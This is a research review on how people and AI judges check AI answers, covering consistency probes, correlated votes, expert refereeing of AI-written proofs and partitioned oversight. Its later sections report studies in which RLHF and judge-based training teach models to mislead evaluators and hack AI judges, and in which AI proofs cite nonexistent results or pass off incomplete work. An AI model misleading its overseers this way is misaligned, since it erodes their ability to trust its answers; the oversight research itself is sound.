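The simplest probes no longer reveal contradictions in every model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. But Yuan and colleagues found a root-mean-square gap of about 22 percentage points in GPT-5.1's forecasts of real events. The results probably differ because their forecaster searched the web separately for each question, so the two answers could rest on different evidence.

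In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday, business and policy scenarios. The two chances should add up to 100%, but their average sum ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash. The contradictions disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. In separate tests on five models, at most 10% of answers rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But between 27% and 47% of answers moved the wrong way when the researchers added evidence that should have steadily raised or lowered a probability.

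The size of the contradiction also depends on how the checker obtains the answers. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of the two should add up to 100%. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 12 points on average. When the researchers instead used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first word, the sum was off by 29 points on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, the gap was 6 points.

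In the most demanding recent test, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short sets of records and asked for the same probability in two ways. In one example, the records imply a 31% chance that a textile plant will close. They also imply a 26% chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure is 11% if the newspaper is careful and 37% if it is careless. Averaging those two figures, weighted by the chances that the newspaper is careful or careless, gives 31% again, to within rounding.

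Potash generated the records from known probabilities, so could measure errors as well as contradictions. The table uses log-odds, a scale on which a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap between the two routes | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
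| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Almost every model passed simpler probes, such as whether the probabilities of all possible causes added up to 100%. On the harder probe, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gaps were largest when the records used words like "usually" instead of numbers and the event required several claims to be true at once.

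A better model can eliminate most of the contradictions in its answers while most of the error remains. GPT-6.1 Sol's contradictions were 78% smaller than Claude Haiku 5.5's, but its errors were only 32% smaller. Even when its two routes agreed closely, its direct answers were off by 0.25 on average, or about 6 points near 50%. Part of this error comes from the wording, because the model had to guess what number Potash had in mind for "usually".

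The gaps do help identify the worst answers. Within each model, answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with small ones, although the two most consistent models had only a handful of large gaps. But a checker can't tell from a gap which route to trust. When the two routes disagreed substantially, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

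### Asking the same model again

Many people just repeat the question instead of testing whether the model's answers are logically consistent. If the answer changes, at least one answer is wrong, so repetition is a weak form of the rewording probe. It can also measure confidence, as when Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence. But a consistent answer may only show that the model makes the same mistake every time.

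Potash separated the two kinds of inconsistency by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted in every wording, so asking again would not remove it.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same language model. They asked each model several times which of two answers was better and took the majority vote. A correlation of 0 would mean that the votes go wrong independently, and 1 that they always go wrong together. On a deliberately tricky set of questions, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one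 vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

A formula for the variance of a vote, given by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, explains why more votes add so little. If *K* votes have the same error rate and every pair has error correlation *ρ*, they reduce random error only as much as

*K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.05.

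This also changes what a checker can conclude from agreement. Yang and colleagues used a standard statistical model of correlated votes that predicted the accuracy of their repeated-vote juries to within 2 points. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, the same model gives these results for three votes:

| Error correlation | How often all three agree | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
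|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 81% |

With independent errors, three matching answers would be close to proof. At a correlation of 0.95, they are barely better evidence than one answer.

### Asking several models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already graded. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded scales, the three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

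If a second judge agrees with 96% of the confident errors, its agreement raises the odds that a confident answer is right by at most 4%, even if it agrees with every correct answer. An 80% chance of being right would rise to about 81%. If the judge agreed with errors only at the independent rate, that chance could rise to 89%.

Some of these errors may be defensible judgments. Several people had graded the text in 72 of the 84 cases, and they had disagreed in 62 of those. The models may also have lacked conventions that the human graders knew. But a checker who wants to know whether an answer meets a human standard faces the same problem, because models can agree on a different standard. The models agreed with one another more than with the human graders on every set of texts with graded scales.

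Voting across models helped little in other tests too. Laddha and colleagues gave 16 small models the correct answers and had them mark solutions as right or wrong. The best panel of three was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Yang and colleagues found that panels from different model families also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

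Asking several models still helps when they disagree, because the disagreement shows which question needs attention. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had used different information, for example if one had read the levee's inspection reports and another had only its sensor readings. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee different information, because both models may have learned from much of the same text.

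### What remains useful as models improve

If a model answers "yes" to both a question and its exact opposite, one of those answers is wrong, no matter how accurate the model usually is. If the model is equally reliable on both wordings, the original answer is wrong in half of these cases. By contrast, when a checker rejects answers from a 99% accurate model on suspicion alone, most of those answers can be correct.

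Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions with 99% accuracy, and asking the opposite of each question exposes 10 of its 100 errors. The probe will also flag about 10 correct answers, because the model got the opposite question wrong. Switching every flagged answer would therefore gain nothing. But if someone examines all 20 and reaches the right answer 80% of the time, they will fix eight errors and make two correct answers wrong, for a net gain of six. The probe misses the other 90 errors.

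The skill therefore survives by the test of improving on deference, provided the probes are sound and someone can settle the contradictions. Rare failures are less of a problem than in spot-checking, because a computer can ask the questions and compare the answers. A 95% chance of finding a type of contradiction that occurs once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 probes, which is impractical for a person but often practical for a program. Models can also write the probes. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate sets of related questions and another model filter them, then checked 150 of the approved sets by hand and found no mistakes.

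*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several methods that make models more consistent through further training. This creates a more serious difficulty, because a developer who trains on a known probe can remove the contradictions without removing the errors behind them. Even a prompt can do this to some extent. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. A checker will probably learn more from unfamiliar probes that combine several facts than from asking for the opposite again.

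Probing for contradictions cannot expose an error that is consistent with all the model's other answers. If a model relies on an old report and treats a levee as unrepaired since 1950, its estimates of the chance that the levee will fail at different times and in different ways can all agree. An engineer who remembers that the levee was rebuilt in 1990 would know that these estimates are too high.

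## What experts see that novices miss

An engineer who remembers that a levee was rebuilt is using one part of domain judgment, recalling facts. The other parts are following each step of an argument, knowing where the difficulty lies, knowing the literature and judging whether a result matters. Specialists usually learn these skills together, but some are losing value much faster than others.

### Recalling facts

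Of the skills experts use to check answers, recall has lost the most value. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. Experts, who had or were working toward a doctorate in the subject, got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterward. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they averaged more than half an hour per question and could use the web freely.

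GPT-4 scored 39%, between the outsiders and the experts, so the questions suited sandwiching experiments. By the end of 2025, leading models answered more than 90% of a strictly vetted subset correctly. An expert who overruled such a model whenever they disagreed would now make the results worse.

Models can now also solve research-level questions with known answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 such questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in the spring of 2026. After five models had tried each question once, 41 remained unsolved. After many more attempts, some by models that think for longer, only 2 did. This count is generous to the models because a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, and a user looking at dozens of conflicting answers would still have to pick the right one. But an expert who has never seen the question can't pick it from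 memory either.

Knowing the basics also helps keep the checker from misleading the model. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 novices debug machine learning systems with two chatbots, one of which flattered and agreed with them much more than the other. With the agreeable chatbot, they were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent longer relying on unhelpful answers, and most did not notice the flattery. The study tested only novices, but experts would probably bring fewer misconceptions for a chatbot to agree with, even if it knew more than they did.

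### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The most detailed evidence on the rest of domain judgment comes from mathematics. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. Anyone could submit solutions to its first batch, in February 2026, and nobody formally graded them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

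*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. In June, 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

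They graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to repair the proof without anyone reviewing the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one grade for each solution:

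| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen solutions passed, meaning they were flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Referees could consult a human proof of every problem, so the test shows what experts can do while they are still ahead of the model. It can't measure how often the referees were wrong, because their verdicts were the final standard.

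### What a careful outsider could have caught

The published summaries show that a non-expert could have spotted some of the 22 failures. At least five of the failed solutions contained an admission that they were incomplete. In one, the admission came near the start and the text then continued as if the problem were solved. A hurried reader could have missed it, but finding it took only careful reading and no mathematics.

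Momus also failed on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The first page of its solution stated two false inequalities about the boxes' side lengths. A referee imagined multiplying every length by the same number *c*. The left side of each inequality would grow by a factor of *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so each inequality would have to fail for some sizes of box. An outsider who tries extreme cases could find this mistake using only school algebra.

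On the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper. The paper contains no such statement. Checking the paper would reveal this, though someone outside the field might need help to be sure that it didn't express the same idea in different notation.

Comparing solutions would have helped too. One problem asked whether a mathematical structure exists. Three systems answered yes and Momus answered no, so an outsider could tell that at least one was wrong. The majority was right in this case, but models often share their mistakes, as the earlier evidence on voting showed.

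A failed solution to a problem about random processes was much harder to catch. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that a process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The proof used a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions that have zero probability of occurring at random, and handling them was the main difficulty.

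This property was labeled the "key point" in the solution, so an outsider could have known which citation to open. They would still have had to notice the missing "almost" and realize it mattered. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate."

### Knowing where the difficulty lies

Referees repeatedly noticed that solutions worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A solution might state that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain it. One solution about matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in algebra and networks, was clearly written and covered the easy material at length, but gave the most important step only one vague paragraph. An outsider could easily take the length and care of the rest as a sign of quality.

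*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for 77 research-level problems, where the mathematician who wrote each problem graded the solutions. Models typically made one false claim or unjustified assumption that made the problem much easier, and confidently called it a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so someone comparing their answers could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

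Knowing which step is hard makes spot-checking much more effective. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and there is time to check four. Four steps chosen at random will include the wrong one 10% of the time. If a specialist can name four suspicious steps that include it 70% of the time, anyone able to check those steps will find seven times as many errors. The specialist can name these steps without reading every line closely.

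Specialists may also know on which problems to be more suspicious of an AI's answer. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, told *Nature* that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in subject or in the ideas the proof required. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) also reports that, according to the ProofCouncil team, some failed solutions lacked one unexpected idea, while others had the right overall approach but did not work out all the details. A checker short of time could therefore concentrate on problems with little closely related published work.

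Experts also grow suspicious when a claimed result would settle an open problem, but this is becoming a less reliable sign of error. Two systems based their solutions to a probability problem on a lemma that the papers they cited did not contain. Referees noted that a slightly weaker version of one system's lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was still open. This was good evidence against the citation, since a published proof of the lemma would have settled the conjecture. Implying an open conjecture used to be good evidence against almost any short proof as well, but models now prove open conjectures, so an expert who dismisses a proof because nobody has managed it before will reject more and more correct ones.

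Experts may also look for the difficulty in the wrong place if they expect the model to follow the human proof. ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes differently from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, so they could still follow an unfamiliar proof. However, they complained that the text did not explain why its main lemma mattered before proving it.

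### Following every step

Following a proof line by line is the most direct way to check it, but it takes a lot of time. One referee called a UCLA proof essentially flawless on a technical level but "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs took a mathematician hours to decipher. Another referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the problems in a ProofCouncil solution on von Neumann algebras. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117 in total.

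Checking only the final answer saves time but is a poor substitute for checking the proof. Schmitt and colleagues attached questions with definite answers to many of their problems. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on these questions but fully solved only an estimated 49% of the proof problems. The correlation between models' scores on the questions and the experts' grades for the corresponding proofs was 0.51, so a right answer often came with a flawed argument.

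Models can take over some of the line-by-line reading. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts had marked the errors. Models varied widely in how well they located the errors. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of the time, but those models are now well out of date. The comparison is still useful because it scores whether a checker finds the actual mistake, and a checker who rejects a wrong solution for the wrong reason can't help anyone repair it.

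By October 2026, models had improved and left fewer mistakes to find. First Proof (2026) reported that for each of the ten problems in its third batch, at least one system gave a correct answer, apart from flaws in writing and citation. Thirty experts again graded the solutions, now scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which allowed for minor, easily corrected errors.

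| System | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

In June, ProofCouncil had passed six problems and OpenAI's entry had passed five, but the results are not directly comparable. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) caution against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also lists newer models behind ProofCouncil, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

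The new scoring took referees' time into account. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank solution or one that admitted it was only partial received zero. This gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they were likely to be wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing for five problems. Its solutions to three of the other five passed. Humanize, which ran on an open-weight model, had no passing solutions, so its referees spent their time on proofs that all contained major errors.

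Even a system that abstains when it should can produce far more proofs than experts can read. On October 6, OpenAI released results on open problems from across mathematics. Jiang and colleagues count 719 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. First Proof needed 30 referees for two days to read 39 short solutions. At that rate, refereeing all 719 manuscripts once in two days would take about 550 people.

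*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A sign error had invalidated a construction that all three withdrawn proofs depended on. A specialist who knows which results rest on the same construction can check that construction once instead of refereeing each paper separately. Machine-checked proofs, which came with 42% of the results, spare experts much of the remaining step-by-step work.

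### When experts disagree

Expert checks depend on the expert's judgment, and specialists often disagree. Schmitt and colleagues had more than one mathematician grade each of a small sample of solutions in IMProofBench, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). The graders gave the same score in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%. Graders who chose scores at random would match 25% of the time and be within one point 62.5% of the time.

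Graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution, such as whether it contained faulty logic or a useful insight. Leaving out answers of "not sure", they agreed between 66.7% and 93.7% of the time, depending on the question. If two graders are each right with probability *a* and make errors independently, they agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 93.7% then implies that each grader is right about 97% of the time, while 66.7% implies about 79%. These are rough estimates. True accuracy could be lower if graders share misconceptions, or higher if they merely had different ideas of what counts as a useful insight.

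Suppose a grader judges whether an argument's logic is sound, and is right 79% of the time for both sound and unsound arguments. By the earlier rule, following the grader's verdicts is better than accepting every argument only if fewer than 79% of the arguments are sound. Graders found logical errors in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions, so a check like this would have been useful for that model. For a model whose logic is sound 95% of the time, following a single grader's verdicts would cause more errors than it prevented. A majority vote of three such graders, erring independently, would be right about 89% of the time, which is still below 95%.

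Disagreements can be more useful than the votes if the experts discuss them. First Proof's referees debated whether one solution deserved major revisions or rejection. It relied on a "fact" that did not appear in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. A grade alone would not have shown that both sides had found the same gap and differed only on how hard it was to fill.

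*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on AI-run safety research, argues that some work on aligning AI systems has no standard as clear as the one mathematicians share for proofs. For example, a research team might have to judge whether a collection of tests shows that a model is safe to release. The team has no known correct answer to check against, and it has to decide before it can see what the model does after release. If most experts are wrong in the same direction, consulting more of them will make the error look better supported. Training AI on their verdicts could then produce safety arguments that persuade experts but are unsound.

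Researchers can often test a checking method by building a case whose answer they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. A method that misses planted flaws should not reassure anyone, even if experts find its theory convincing.

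This reply answers only part of the argument. People can only plant flaws they can think of and know how to create, and a more capable model may have flaws of a different kind. Finding planted flaws also doesn't show how much evidence is enough for a release. But testing with planted flaws replaces some disagreements about whether a method sounds plausible with a detection rate that researchers can keep measuring as models improve.

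### When each specialist knows only one field

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the immune system, and a cardiologist may be able to rule out the heart without knowing the actual cause. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments, without anyone knowing the right answers.

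Suppose that each question has *K* options, that exactly one is right, and that a specialist rules out one of the wrong options at random. The model has accuracy *p*, so it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. When it is wrong, its answer is the ruled-out option in one of every *K* − 1 cases on average. The share of all questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore

*q* = (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *p* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

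Suppose specialists can rule out one wrong option on each four-option question, and a model picks that option 10% of the time. If the model picks each of the three wrong options equally often, it makes another 20% of errors that the specialists don't catch, and its accuracy is 70%.

Ruling out an option gives less information than supplying the answer, so the estimate needs more questions. To match the precision of one complete answer, it takes

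(*K* − 2 + *p*)/*p*

partial ones. With four options, this is about 3.9 at 70% accuracy and 3.0 at 99%. The cost of measuring accuracy this way instead of with full answers therefore doesn't grow as the model improves.

The hardest part is making sure the ruled-out option is random. If specialists rule out whichever option looks most absurd, a good model will almost never choose it, and the formula will give an accuracy near 100% even if the model is often wrong. A safer procedure is to select one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is right. If the specialist says no, the option is a random wrong one, and if the specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct answer.

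Specialists' errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose 2% of the options they rule out are right. A model with 99% accuracy would then pick a ruled-out option about 2.3% of the time, mostly because the specialist was wrong, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at 93%. Measuring a very accurate model would require specialists who almost never rule out a right answer, or a correction based on an estimate of their error rate.

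When used to check individual answers, this method exposes only a third of a model's errors on four-option questions, but each specialist needs to know much less. The flood-defense review might attribute a levee failure to poor soil, faulty construction, bad maintenance or an unusually high river. If it attributes the failure to soil, a soil scientist who can rule that out can show that the review is wrong, even if the true cause lies outside soil science.

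### Knowing the literature and judging what matters

Experts who know the literature can recognize when a proof borrows from earlier work without proper credit, as happened with First Proof's geometry problem. Three of the systems solved it by adapting Richard Schwartz's recent proof about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper with a half twist. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system followed parts of his argument so closely that they reused its labels, but neither cited his paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for another part of the solution. One referee's comments made clear that he was Schwartz.

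An outsider could see the resemblance with both texts side by side, but would first have to know which paper to open. Software is getting better at this. First Proof found that citations had improved substantially by October, though referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model, raised the number to seven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the October results, promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

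Experts still seem to have an advantage in knowing what the literature lacks. The referees rejected the supposed "fact" about matroids, for which ProofCouncil had cited two papers. An outsider could have opened both papers, one of which proved only a special case while the other was irrelevant. But a bad citation doesn't show that no good one exists, and the referees needed familiarity with the whole field to say that the fact was not in print. A model that searches more thoroughly than any person may eventually do this better too.

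Experts' judgment of whether a result matters is harder to measure. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had compiled that ranking. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but still expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to do many new things with them, some of practical value. This kind of judgment may take years to test, and it depends on people understanding the proofs as well as accepting them.

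Choosing questions raises the same difficulty. Nikhil Srivastava, another First Proof organizer, told Moskowitz about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months and found that one of them was really good. When good questions are this rare, even a skilled judge will pick many poor ones. Someone who recognizes 90% of the good questions but also picks 5% of the others would choose about six from every 100, and on average one in six or seven of those would be good. Still, reading six questions closely is much easier than working on all 100.

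Whether a finding is new can depend on work that no search would reveal. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

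Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). The dispute is about who found the system first and how, not whether it exists. The system's function was still unknown in early October. A reviewer who had read every published paper on bacterial enzymes could not have known about the Copenhagen work.

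## Weighing persuasive answers and opposing arguments

A checker who can't follow a proof and doesn't know the related literature can still ask whether it sounds right. They may notice how fluent, detailed and confident it is, and whether it uses a specialist's terms.

These signs help only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones read like expert work, and the checker rejects the rest. The detection rate is then 60% and the false alarm rate is 20%, so *d*/*f* is 3, and the check is better than deference until the model's accuracy reaches 75%. Such a gap is plausible for human authors, because someone who uses surgical terms correctly has probably studied surgery. But a language model can write in the same style whether or not its answer is right. If 95% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones read like expert work,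 *d*/*f* falls to 1.4, and the check is better than deference only until accuracy reaches about 58%.

Wrong answers can even seem more plausible than correct ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 67.2% of the correct ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones. An answer they rejected was therefore more likely to be right than one they accepted. The researchers attribute this result to their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. But training on human approval can have a similar effect, because it mainly removes the errors that raters notice.

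### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like a confident tone, the model will learn to use it in both right and wrong answers, and the tone will no longer help anyone tell them apart.

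*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, a 48% increase. Weasel words and empty rhetoric also became more common in answers to a set of political questions. Earlier research summarized in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

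The reward model can add its own mistakes. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward model scored a vague list of broad topics higher.

### How training changed what people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly measure how RLHF affects human checkers. They compared answers from the same models before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers. In the first task, the model answered a two-option question about one of the QuALITY stories from Bowman's experiment and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a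 program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

The 35 evaluators for the stories were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
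|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points on the stories and by 18.3 points on the programs, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs.

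Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed its mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators then had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

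The programming reward helps explain this. People in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest official tests. Training therefore favored programs that passed the kind of test people usually write. A checker who tried unusual inputs would probably have caught more errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the story task were not given the stories, and that the model being trained was given versions cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the easiest way to increase its reward was to make its answers sound better.

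When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version in the table's second row and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also seems to depend on other details of the set-up.

Chandna and colleagues still think that training on approval can reward misleading people, and note that this has happened in commercial products. The original measurements remain good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model's answers when its training rewards persuasion but not accuracy. They are a poor estimate of the size of the effect when the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The reward often can't do that on questions beyond the raters' knowledge, though a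 highly capable model might know the answer where the model tested had to guess.

### How fast models learn to fool a judge

Most of the newer experiments use AI judges, which are practical to consult at every step of training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small language models solve grade-school math problems, judge their own solutions and train on those judgments. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from writing out their reasoning. When the models could write it out, there were fewer errors to disguise and the effect was much smaller.

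Judges not used in the training also missed the new errors. Even when three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

A judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. People can do the same by covering the model's answer until they have worked out their own, but only on problems they can solve. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it accepts wrong answers no more often than it makes errors. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems. Someone who could solve 40% would also accept few wrong answers this way, but would reject most of the right ones.

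In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how quickly and how far such exploitation goes. Wang scored it from 0 (the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start) to 1 (the judge accepts all of them). The table shows results for the smaller of Wang's two models against three judges from the same family.

| Size of the judge, in parameters | Training steps to reach 0.3 | Level after 100 to 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
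|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 14 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 17 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 49 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Each step used 64 attempted solutions, so the weakest judge was substantially fooled after about 900 attempts. Across 12 pairings of models and judges, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Judges that were initially better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones were fooled less, but 12 pairings were too few to show whether the judge's own ability or the gap between it and the model determines how quickly the judge is fooled.

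The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one wrong solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Anyone who redoes the addition will catch this error, but someone who only checks that the method is sensible may not. These were small models, and no person could rate answers at this speed. But a reward model that imitates people can, and it will probably miss some of the same errors they do.

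### Debate and consultancy

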